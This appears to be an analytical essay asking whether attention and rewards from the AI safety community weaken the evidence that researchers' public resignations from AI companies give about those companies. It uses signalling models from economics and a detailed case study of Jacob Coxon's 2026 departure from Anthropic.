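# Reputational rewards for public exits within the AI safety community

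## Public resignations and the question of reward

Since 2023, several researchers have left the companies that build the most advanced AI and said publicly that they did so because of the technology's dangers or how their employer dealt with them. Journalists, politicians and other researchers treat these announcements as evidence about the companies, partly because the person who resigns gives up a well-paid job, often some shares in a fast-growing firm, and perhaps the goodwill of future employers. However, the sizeable community of people who worry about severe risks from AI can reward that person with attention, respect, work or money. If such rewards make up for much of what the person gave up, the announcement is weaker evidence than it first appears. People who follow the industry disagree about how far this has happened.

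### The companies and the AI safety community

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI's declared aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the company defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do the most economically valuable work that humans now do.

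These companies also employ people to work on safety. Some work on models already in use, for example to stop a chatbot from writing malware or explaining how to make a biological weapon. Others look for ways to keep a future, much more capable system under human control, which Goldman calls AGI safety. The two kinds of work overlap, since AGI safety researchers devised some of the most effective methods for controlling current models.

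OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams several times. Its "superalignment" team looked for ways to control systems more capable than all humans combined. In May 2024 the company dissolved the team and moved its work into other research, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). A "mission alignment" team that OpenAI created the same year no longer existed by February 2026 (CNN, 2026). That summer the company merged its safety and research teams under a single executive, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

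Beyond these teams, the AI safety community includes independent and academic researchers, non-profits, funders, campaigners, and online forums such as LessWrong, all working on severe risks from AI. Some members work inside the companies, and people move between them and the rest of the community. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had earlier worked at AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two research organisations in the community. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recounts that Anthropic began in 2021, when its founders quit OpenAI, and has since presented itself as the more safety-minded company.

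Part of the community's money comes from organisations with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is especially concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, think the community exaggerates the danger. They also told Goldman's readers that the community's influence would lead to laws that stifle innovation.

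Only some members of the AI safety community publicly oppose the AI companies. Together with allied journalists and politicians, they form a critic network. A researcher who resigns with a public accusation may gain standing with this network but lose it with former colleagues who also belong to the community, so the reputational reward depends on the audience.

### Seven departures

A public exit means leaving an AI company and publicly citing safety concerns as the reason. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted at least five notable exits or mass statements of this sort since 2023. The seven departures below matter most for the question of reward, though some fit the definition loosely.

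- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in order to speak freely about the risks of AI.
- April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as AGI approached.
- May 2024: Jan Leike, co-head of superalignment, left OpenAI and wrote on 17 May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- 23 October 2024: Miles Brundage, who led a policy team, announced that he was leaving OpenAI and said that large gaps remained in the world's readiness for AGI.
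- 9 February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, head of the Safeguards Research team, left Anthropic with a letter warning that "the world is in peril".
- 9 February 2026: Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT and published her reasons on 11 February.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly.

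CNN dates Sharma's letter to a Tuesday, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reproduces his own post, which is dated a day earlier, on Monday. The date of Brundage's announcement comes from Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024), and the two dates for Hitzig come from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

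Headlines tend to inaccurately call all of these people safety researchers. Leike and Sharma ran technical safety teams, although Anthropic told CNN that Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Kokotajlo and Brundage worked on governance and policy. In the New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, Hitzig described spending two years helping to shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, and guiding some early safety policies. Coxon worked on making models more capable through pretraining, the first large stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a vast body of data. He could therefore speak with authority about the pace of progress, but less directly about the quality of either company's safety research.

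The reasons vary as well. Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, found little in common between the February departures that other reporters had called a wave. Sharma wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He came nearest to criticising Anthropic when he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", in the letter quoted at length in The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic and says the ‘world is in peril’*. Hitzig objected that advertisers could exploit what users confide to a chatbot, a serious worry but not one about catastrophe. Hinton wanted to speak freely, which is not a particular criticism of Google. Brundage thought that OpenAI's own leaders would agree that nobody was ready yet. That leaves Leike, Kokotajlo and Coxon as the clear cases.

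Even in the plain cases, the allegation is often a forecast. Kokotajlo writes that he lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave around the time of AGI, which had not yet arrived. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. Hitzig expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow the company's stated principles but doubted that later ones would. Leike is the exception, since he described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over priorities and a decline that had already happened.

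Nobody can check a forecast about a company's future conduct against the company's records. To decide how seriously to take it, an outsider has to ask whether the person making it is well placed to judge and whether they are sincere. What the person gave up to speak is one of the few available clues to their sincerity, so it matters a great deal whether someone else made up for that loss.

### Quiet exits, dismissals and whistleblowing

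A quiet exit means leaving the same kind of job without public criticism. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led superalignment with Leike. He announced his departure a couple of days before Leike did and said he was confident that the company would develop safe and beneficial AGI. Lichtenberg still counts his departure as safety-motivated because it followed months of conflict over the company's direction.

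Outsiders often supply a motive for a departure. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected they shared his view. Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that OpenAI lost several more senior people from the safety side of the company in the summer of 2026, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam. Such departures may reflect alarm, a lost argument over who reports to whom, or a better offer, and we cannot tell which from the departure alone.

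Dismissal differs from resignation because the employee did not choose to give up the job. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections; she called the accusation "absolutely false". In either case, losing the job does not show how strong her convictions were, though her willingness to object while she held it may. Sometimes people dispute whether a departure was a resignation or a dismissal. When Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left xAI, the company they had founded with Elon Musk, they posted friendly farewells, while Musk suggested that he had pushed them out, according to Tech Brew (2026).

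Whistleblowing means disclosing non-public information about wrongdoing to a regulator or the press, and a person can do it without resigning. News reports confuse whistleblowing with resigning. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline, but Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, objected that Coxon had revealed nothing that was not already public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, similarly complained that Coxon provided no emails, screenshots or account of a particular decision that went wrong. Without documents to examine, outsiders have only an informed person's opinion and the fact that this person quit.

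### Why people disagree about the evidence

People who find public exits persuasive point to what the person gives up. Someone who thought the company was careful would have little reason to leave behind the salary, the shares and a place near the field's most advanced research, so a person who does leave presumably believes the accusation. Economists call such a resignation a costly signal, an act that informs others because someone without the belief would find it harder to justify. Forlini otherwise thought Coxon too vague to be of much use, but credited him with "putting his money where his mouth is" by leaving his Anthropic shares behind. The sacrifice suggests that the person is sincere, but a sincere person can still be wrong about the company.

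Lab defenders, meaning people who argue that a resignation is weak evidence against the company, whether or not they work there, dispute the premise. They argue that the AI safety community now rewards public exits. A researcher who leaves with an accusation can expect an audience, which in Coxon's case reached more than 100 million people overnight. They can also expect admiration from people whose opinion they value and a fair chance of a job or grant at an organisation that shares their concern. On this view, the strength of the evidence depends on the net loss the person expects when they decide, which is what they expect to lose by a public exit minus what they expect to gain. If that net loss is small or negative, someone with weak convictions might make the same announcement, so outsiders should learn little from it.

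### Leaving and announcing

A researcher who resigns publicly makes two decisions, whether to leave and whether to explain why in public, but both arguments treat them as one. Manthorpe observes that people who leave AI companies can do so with great fanfare if they choose. Hitzig left on a Monday and her essay appeared that Wednesday, but she could have left without publishing it.

Employees can also speak out without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.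 Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports. So a belief that AI may be catastrophic does not distinguish those who leave from those who stay. Coxon's departure conveyed the narrower point that he no longer thought the danger could justify working there.

The two decisions also have different costs. Leaving means losing pay and any unvested shares, which the employer has promised but the employee does not yet own. If a company promises 4,800 shares over four years, with none vesting before six months, an employee who leaves after five months owns none and one who leaves after six owns 600. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and, by his account to Axios, needed six. He left before he owned any Anthropic shares, rather than handing shares back as some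 reports implied, and he still holds equity in OpenAI. He would have forfeited the same amount had he left without saying anything publicly.

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the employer, usually in return for money or some other benefit. Someone who has signed one can still resign over safety, but risks a legal claim or the loss of the benefit by saying so. Silence is therefore poor evidence that a departing employee was content. Kokotajlo declined to sign additional confidentiality obligations when he left OpenAI, so he could explain his reasons afterwards. Someone with the same opinion who had signed would have appeared to leave without complaint.

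Most reputational rewards likewise depend on the announcement. A non-profit may hire a quiet leaver for their skill, but a resignation nobody hears about brings no interviews or public admiration. This helps the lab defenders' case in one respect. A researcher who would have left this year anyway loses the pay and unvested shares whether or not they speak, so those losses should not count as a sacrifice made for the accusation. Speaking adds mainly legal risk and hostility from the industry, and the rewards should be weighed against those smaller losses alone. For a researcher who would otherwise have stayed, all the lost pay does count. Outsiders rarely know which kind of researcher they are looking at, and the prospect of a warm reception may itself persuade an undecided employee to leave.

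The distinction also affects how to read the apparent rise in resignations. Henry Shevlin, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, told Manthorpe that the early 2026 wave of resignations was partly an illusion, because walkouts had become more newsworthy as AI grew in importance. But he thought heated debate inside the companies might also be driving more people out. A larger audience could persuade people who would once have left quietly to give their reasons in public, so the number of public exits could rise even if the share of safety staff who leave in protest stayed the same.

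## How rewards and costs change what a resignation shows

A warm reception weakens the evidence from public exits only if it changes who leaves. It may prompt researchers to leave who were already alarmed but had too much to lose by resigning, and outsiders could then be better informed. It may also attract people who have little reason for alarm and would enjoy the attention, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two groups apart. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, using examples such as university degrees, blood donation and credit scores.

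### Why the difference in cost matters

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. The employer cannot see how productive each worker is, but can see how much education each has. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, counting effort as well as money, and does not make either more productive.

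Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is less than 1 whenever *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 whenever *y*\* is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, so the employer keeps finding that educated workers are better, as it believed.

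An education requirement of 1.9 sorts the workers no better than one of 1.1; it only makes the more productive workers spend more. The requirement just has to be high enough to put off the less productive workers, so a large cost is unnecessary. Nor is a large cost enough to make education informative. If education cost both groups the same, they would respond identically to any wage offer, and the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was. The employer would also learn nothing if education came only in blocks of three units, because even the more productive workers would then refuse to buy it.

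All the workers can get an education without the employer learning which of them are more productive. Suppose half the workers belong to each group, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to the rest. Even the less productive workers then gain by studying, because they end up with 1.1 after the cost of studying, instead of 1. All the applicants are educated, and the average worker is worth the 1.5 that the employer pays.

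Biologists have had a similar argument about whether animal signals must be costly to be honest. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle holds that they must. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) derived a general solution for such signals and found that an honest one can have any cost, even a negative one, which means that the sender benefits from it however the receiver responds. Honesty depends on the trade-off an animal would face if it signalled more than its quality warranted. According to *The Handicap Principle*, a critique of the idea, an influential model by Grafen misled people because its equations concern marginal cost, the extra cost of signalling a little more, while its conclusions concern total cost. By the same logic, a researcher could benefit from a public exit and still be sending an honest signal,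 provided that someone without the belief would have lost by it.

Salary and shares are worth roughly as much to a researcher who trusts the company as to one who does not, so giving them up does not by itself show which kind of researcher has resigned. Spence also counts psychic costs, which differ between the two. A researcher who thinks the company is reckless may be ashamed to stay, while a contented colleague who left would give up work they believe in. The money still matters, because the more a researcher would lose, the more strongly they must believe the company is reckless before they resign.

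Rewards enter the same calculation. Spence noted that education may also bring status, which belongs with the wage. If the requirement is 1.5 and every educated worker also gains status worth 0.6, a less productive worker ends up with 1.1 by studying and 1 by not studying. Everyone then studies, so education no longer shows who is more productive. The employer can restore the distinction by raising the requirement above 1.6. Outsiders have less room to raise the requirement for resignations, because a person either quits or does not. They can still give extra credit to someone who, like Coxon, left shortly before any shares vested.

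*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines a signal of ability that became easy for nearly everyone to send. Programmers on the website Freelancer.com used to show their ability by tailoring each application to the job, which was easier for abler workers. Before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as asking for $26 less. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring far less, and it stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulated market without the signal, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Language models weakened the signal by closing the gap in effort between able and less able workers. A reward that every leaver values equally doesn't change how much harder it is for contented researchers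 to resign than for worried ones, but it can still lead some contented researchers to resign.

### Rewards that obscure the motive

People also differ in how much they want the reward. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) assumes that people do good deeds because they care about the cause, want a material reward, and want others to think well of them. In its model, *v*<sub>a</sub> is how much someone cares about the cause, *v*<sub>y</sub> is how much they value the material reward, and *y* is the size of that reward. If everyone cares equally about reputation, observers can infer the sum *v*<sub>a</sub> + *y v*<sub>y</sub> from the size of a person's contribution, but they cannot separate its two parts.

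When how much people care (*v*<sub>a</sub>) is unrelated to how much they value the reward (*v*<sub>y</sub>), the weight that observers should give the deed as evidence of caring is 1/(1 + *y*²θ²), where *y* is the size of the reward and θ is the spread of *v*<sub>y</sub> divided by the spread of *v*<sub>a</sub>. With equal spreads, the weight is 1 if there is no reward, 0.5 if *y* is 1, and 0.2 if *y* is 2. The reward weakens the evidence because observers don't know who especially values it. If everyone valued it equally, θ would be zero and the weight would stay at 1 however large the reward, because observers could subtract its effect.

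A researcher who resigns in public mostly gains attention and admiration, which work in a similar way. Publicity encourages good deeds, but if some people crave it more than others, observers suspect everyone who receives it of acting to get it. In one version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, when publicity is already intense, making a good deed eight times as visible leads observers to give the deed a quarter as much weight, so the average reputational incentive to do it only doubles.

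Rewards can also put sincere people off. Bénabou and Tirole discuss an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women and 28% of the men agreed. An offer of about $7 cut the women's rate to 30%. The men's rate rose to 37%, but that change was not statistically significant. When people could give the money to a cancer charity, the women's rate returned to 53%. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the women cared more about appearing compassionate, and that being paid made them look less so. Similarly, a worried researcher who fears looking like a publicity-seeker might leave quietly, which would mean fewer sincere people among those who speak out.

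Refusing the reward may not help. Observers who are unsure how much a person cares about their image may take the refusal as a sign that the person is anxious to look disinterested. Bénabou and Tirole describe a case where everyone who cares about image accepts the payment to blend in with people who do not care about it. An audience can instead admire only people who make a visible sacrifice. This separates committed people from the rest if the sacrifice is easier for committed people to bear, but it also encourages sincere people to give things up when the only benefit is to their credibility.

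The reputational reward for a public exit may shrink as more people seek it. Bénabou and Tirole distinguish the honour of doing something admirable from the stigma of not doing it. For rare and heroic acts, honour matters more than stigma, and it fades as others join in. The tenth researcher to denounce an employer may therefore receive less admiration than the first, which would limit how many exits the reward can encourage.

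Frankel and Kartik (2019) reach a more general result in *Muddled Information*. Each person in their model has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can go beyond it. Gaming ability includes skill, but also how much a person stands to gain and how willing they are to cheat (Frankel and Kartik, 2020 slides). As the stakes rise, people exaggerate by different amounts, and their actions become more informative about their gaming ability and less informative about their natural action. This problem doesn't arise in Spence's model, where workers differ in only one way.

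Frankel and Kartik also find that showing an action to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. Before public exits became news, a resignation letter might have circulated among colleagues who could judge it well. If its writer now expects millions of readers, those colleagues may learn less from it because they can't be sure whether it was written for them or for the public.

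One remedy is for observers to commit in advance to responding less strongly than the data seem to justify. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows why this helps. In its illustration, observers who keep adjusting to the evidence settle on a response of 0.7 for each unit of the action they see. They would judge people more accurately at 0.6, because people would exaggerate less, but the data would then justify a response of 0.75, so every observer would be tempted to react more. A single search engine can hold itself to such a rule, but competing newspapers, funders and campaigners probably cannot, since an editor who plays down a dramatic resignation loses the story to a rival.

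Higher stakes do not always make the evidence worse. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) examines a Brazilian school exam that universities in different states began using for admissions in different years. The gap between private-school and state-school pupils widened by about 10%, consistent with richer families buying more coaching. But the correlation between exam scores and later success at university also rose, by roughly 10–30% depending on the measure. Pupils who prepared hard were apparently showing diligence or learning things they later needed. Similarly, researchers who respond to the prospect of the safety community's regard may also have thought harder about safety. The comparison is stronger if the reward leads people who resign to make a careful case than if it only leads them to announce that they have quit.

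### A toy model of public exits

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose a company's conduct on safety is either sound or poor. Each researcher's private level of concern follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 if the conduct is sound or 1 if it is poor. A researcher exits publicly when their concern exceeds *t*, the net cost they expect after subtracting rewards such as attention and job offers.

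The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence as how many times more probable an event is if a claim is true than if it is false. An outsider who starts with even odds on the claim and sees an event with a ratio of 7 should move to odds of 7 to 1, or a probability of about 87%. Information in bits measures how much the outsider can expect to learn from one researcher's choice, whatever that choice is. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

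| Net cost *t* | Exit rate if conduct is sound | Exit rate if conduct is poor | Likelihood ratio of an exit, for poor conduct | Likelihood ratio of silence, for sound conduct | Information from one researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.0 | 1.16 | 0.045 bits |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.109 bits |
| 0 | 50% | 84.1% | 1.7 | 3.15 | 0.099 bits |

Lab defenders are right that a single resignation is weaker evidence when leaving is rewarded. As the net cost of leaving falls from 2 to 0, the likelihood ratio drops from 7.0 to 1.7, and an outsider who began at even odds ends up at 63% instead of 87%. The ratio drops because milder concern is then enough to make someone leave, and such concern is common at well-run companies too.

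However, a researcher's decision to stay is more informative when resigning is easy. When resigning is hard, nearly everyone stays whatever the company does, so staying gives outsiders almost no reassurance. At even prior odds, one researcher's choice carries more than twice as much information at *t* = 0.5 as at *t* = 2. Making resignation easier can therefore leave outsiders better informed, even though each resignation is weaker evidence.

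In this model, information peaks at *t* = 0.5 and declines as *t* falls further. At *t* = −1, where researchers expect to profit from leaving, an exit has a ratio of 1.16 and silence has a ratio of 7.0, the reverse of the figures at *t* = 2. The total is again 0.045 bits. Outsiders also benefit only if they count the people who stayed. A newspaper reader who hears about each departure, but never about the researchers who had the same opportunity and stayed, gets weaker evidence from each exit and misses the stronger evidence from silence.

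### A few people who leave for the reward

So far everyone has faced the same net cost. Now suppose that 5% of researchers value the attention so much that they will exit publicly whatever the company does, while the other 95% still face a net cost of 2. The exit rate rises to 7.2% at a sound company and 20.1% at a poor one, so the likelihood ratio of an exit falls from 7.0 to 2.8.

The evidence from silence stays at 1.16, because the reward-seekers never stay silent, so it does not offset this loss. The information from one researcher's choice therefore falls from 0.045 bits to 0.026. Bénabou and Tirole find the same pattern when some people take part in a good deed regardless. Taking part then distinguishes a person less, while the stigma of abstaining does not change.

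Exits made for the reward lower the ratio most where sincere exits are rarest. At *t* = 0.5, the same 5% reduce it only from 2.2 to 2.1, because so many sincere people also leave. At *t* = 3, the ratio is 16.9 when all exits are sincere, but it falls to 2.9 if just 1% of researchers leave for the reward. A large sacrifice by most leavers therefore does little to protect the ratio if outsiders cannot tell which leavers made it.

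In the model, at *t* = 0.5, almost a third of the researchers at a well-run company would denounce it. Nothing like that has happened at any frontier AI company, so either most researchers still face a high net cost or they are less worried than the model assumes. A general fall in cost therefore matters less to the dispute than whether a small minority now finds a public exit attractive for its own sake, and whether outsiders can recognise its members.

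### What the toy model leaves out

The model assumes that outsiders know *t*, but they do not. They may know a person's salary and guess at their shares, but they do not know how much the person enjoys attention, how much they have saved, or whether they already wanted to change jobs. The model also treats everyone who does not exit publicly as silent, including people who left under a non-disparagement agreement, whose silence should not reassure anyone.

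Researchers' concerns are also unlikely to be independent, because colleagues see the same events, read the same forums and talk to each other. Two exits at *t* = 2 would have a combined ratio of about 49 if the concerns were independent, but the second departure usually adds much less than the first. One departure may also make the next one easier.

A company's conduct may affect the cost of criticising it. Suppose a poorly run company retaliates, so that its researchers face a net cost of 3 while those at a sound company face 2. The exit rate is then 2.3% at both, so an exit doesn't help distinguish one kind of company from the other. Community support that offset the retaliation would bring the ratio of exit rates back to 7.0. Some rewards therefore make exits more informative, because they offset a cost that falls mainly on people with something to report.

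### Sincerity and accuracy

Someone who resigns sincerely can still be wrong about the company, however much they gave up. Spence made a similar point about workers, that the cost of a signal can be correlated with one kind of ability but not another, so the signal may be useful for some jobs but not others.

In the toy model, average concern is one standard deviation higher at a poorly run company than at a well-run one. That difference is reasonable for a researcher who is well placed to see what happens there, but for someone further from the relevant decisions it might be 0.3 standard deviations. An exit at a net cost of 2 would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.0 instead of 7.0, even though the person is just as sincere and gives up just as much. If their concern had nothing to do with how the company behaved, the ratio would be 1 however much they gave up.

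General pessimism has a similar effect. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous whoever builds it might have a level of concern 1.5 higher than their colleagues' at any company. A net cost of 2 would then affect this researcher as a cost of 0.5 would affect their colleagues, so their exit has a ratio of 2.2. Outsiders may learn a lot about the researcher's view of AI but much less about this employer. Conversely, a public exit by someone known for trusting the company would be stronger evidence than one by a long-standing critic.

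### Rewards for being right

The effect of a reward also depends on when it arrives. Interviews and praise usually go to anyone who makes a striking exit. A reward that came only if the accusation proved correct would attract different people, because those who doubted their own accusations would have less reason to expect it.

Suppose the 5% who care only about the reward receive it only if the company's conduct turns out to be poor. If what they give up by leaving is worth four-fifths as much as the reward, they expect to gain by leaving only when they put the chance of poor conduct above 80%. Starting from even odds, reaching 80% requires a level of concern of about 1.9. They now behave much like their sincere colleagues, and the ratio for an exit recovers from 2.8 to 6.9. This works only if the reward is not too large. If what they give up is worth only a tenth as much as the reward,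 they expect to gain whenever they put that chance above 10%, and the ratio falls back to 2.9. Experiments on whistleblower rewards offer some of the nearest evidence on how closely real people follow such calculations.

Having a reputation to protect can also make a person's claims more credible. Spence observed that people who frequently send signals have a reason to be reliable because others will remember whether they were, whereas job applicants are in the market too rarely to build such a reputation. Few people resign in protest more than once. But those who go on to work as researchers, forecasters or campaigners will make further claims, so they have more to lose if what they said when they resigned proves wrong than someone who plans to leave the field.

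Accuracy is hard to reward when the accusation is a forecast. Coxon's forecast could take years to test, and if Anthropic behaved well, its critics could say the warning had worked. Former colleagues and internal records could in principle confirm or contradict Leike's complaint about OpenAI's priorities. If audiences waited for such confirmation before fully admiring someone who resigned, employees would have less reason to exaggerate and more reason to make specific claims when they leave.

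## How media attention reaches people who resign publicly

Media attention can offset some of what a researcher expects to lose by resigning publicly only if they foresee it before deciding to leave. How much they can foresee depends on how a resignation becomes news and how much of that process they or their allies can arrange. Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 drew by far the largest audience of any public exit to date, and reporters covered nearly every stage of it.

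### From a resignation to a national story

Coxon announced his departure in seven posts on X. In the first, he said he had resigned that day and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Someone who read only that post would still have understood the accusation.

Jacob Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive on his resignation before he posted about it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. An exclusive gives an editor a reason to run a story prominently, and it lets the person resigning explain themselves at length to one reporter. Ramkumar (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over 'Out-of-Control' AI Fears*, reported that Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts earnest. But he objected that no company could responsibly build AGI without government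 intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Coxon therefore came across as a milder critic of Anthropic in the newspaper than in his first post. Ramkumar also presented the resignation as a sign of growing concern inside the leading companies, which suggests that earlier departures had helped make this one newsworthy.

The posts appeared on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with them, and The Next Web had published a story about it by 12:33 a.m. in California. Lichtenberg reports that two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Journalists would normally expect a company to deny an accusation, but here senior employees confirmed it, which gave the press a second story within hours. By the end of the week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,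 had also expressed agreement. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and notes that he also published a plan to keep building.

The Associated Press reported, in a story MPR News carried on Wednesday afternoon, that more than 100 million people had seen the announcement overnight. Axios reported over 115 million views by that evening, and paddo counted 169 million by Sunday 13 September, so about two-thirds of Sunday's total came within a day of posting. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so fewer people saw it than these figures suggest.

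On the Wednesday, Coxon gave interviews to Axios, Wired and TIME (Booth, 2026, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). He did not answer the Associated Press's messages. Someone created a Wikipedia article about him the same day. Wikipedia accepts articles only on people who have received significant coverage in reliable, independent sources, and, as Gizmodo remarked, Coxon apparently now met that standard.

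Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who usually votes with the Democrats, was working to introduce a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. None of the earlier warnings that Lichtenberg examined had drawn such a quick response from both American parties. For someone who resigns to change policy, a senator's interest may matter more than the number of views. It also gives newspapers a reason to keep covering the resignation after the first day.

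### The dispute over who helped

Coxon needed help to get some of this publicity, and his critics wanted to know who had provided it. He told Fox News that no third party was involved. The online publication Pirate Wires disputed this on 24 September. Its post announcing the story, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking his interviews. The firm represents many prominent people in AI safety. One source, who Pirate Wires says has direct knowledge, added that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known figure in the field, that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

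The allegation about Coxon's own interviews does not establish when DEY. began working for him. Journalists ask for interviews once a story spreads, so the firm may have started on the Wednesday, when large news organisations were suddenly trying to reach a previously unknown researcher. Help that began then could have influenced his decision to resign only if he had been counting on it.

The allegation about Soares, which comes from one person, concerns the period before the announcement. If the source is right, the firm knew roughly when Coxon would go public. It could have learned this from Coxon or from a friend he had told, and neither would show that he was a client.

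The two accounts of Coxon's interviews contradict each other only if he was already receiving the kind of help DEY. gave and meant to deny it. Someone who takes a question about third parties to mean "did an organisation put you up to this?" might truthfully say no while a publicist arranges his interviews. If Coxon did have professional help and knowingly denied it, he misled viewers, and they would have reason to trust him less on matters they cannot check. Pirate Wires also has a side in the argument, since it calls the firm's clients "safetyists" and the public reaction a "panic", but it could still be right about who booked the interviews.

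Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had offered a less dramatic explanation two weeks earlier. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he called the episode "an opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspected that Coxon had told AI safety advocacy groups about his plan in group chats, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the word. Lambert presented this as a guess and described such coordination as normal practice. He thought Coxon could have asked some prominent politicians too, but that other politicians had more likely joined in because the issue was already gaining ground.

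Lambert also noted that Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Together with the exclusive, this made the resignation look like a well-executed campaign. But Lambert concluded that Coxon was sincere and that nobody, including Coxon, knew how far the news would spread. His judgement carries some weight because he does not share Coxon's fears. He considers human extinction from AI too unlikely to be worth discussing, and thinks many people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch.

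The evidence that Coxon had help before the announcement therefore consists of an exclusive he arranged himself, a plausible guess about group chats, and one anonymous source's claim about another man's interviews. None of it indicates that anyone promised him publicity before he decided to leave, which would have made leaving less of a sacrifice. A later offer could have changed how he announced the decision, but not the decision itself.

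Using a publicist is weak evidence of a person's motive. Someone who craved fame would want one, and so would someone who believed the public was in danger and wanted to warn as many people as possible. If both are equally likely to seek help, learning that someone had it should not change an outsider's opinion of their sincerity. An attempt to hide the help would be more informative.

### Why Coxon reached more people than earlier leavers

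| Person | Date | How they went public | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | May 2023 | Interview with the New York Times | No view count |
| Leike | May 2024 | Posts on X | 6.1 million views |
| Sharma | February 2026 | Resignation letter posted on X | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Hitzig | February 2026 | Essay in the New York Times | No view count |
| Coxon | September 2026 | Wall Street Journal exclusive and posts on X | 169 million views in five days |

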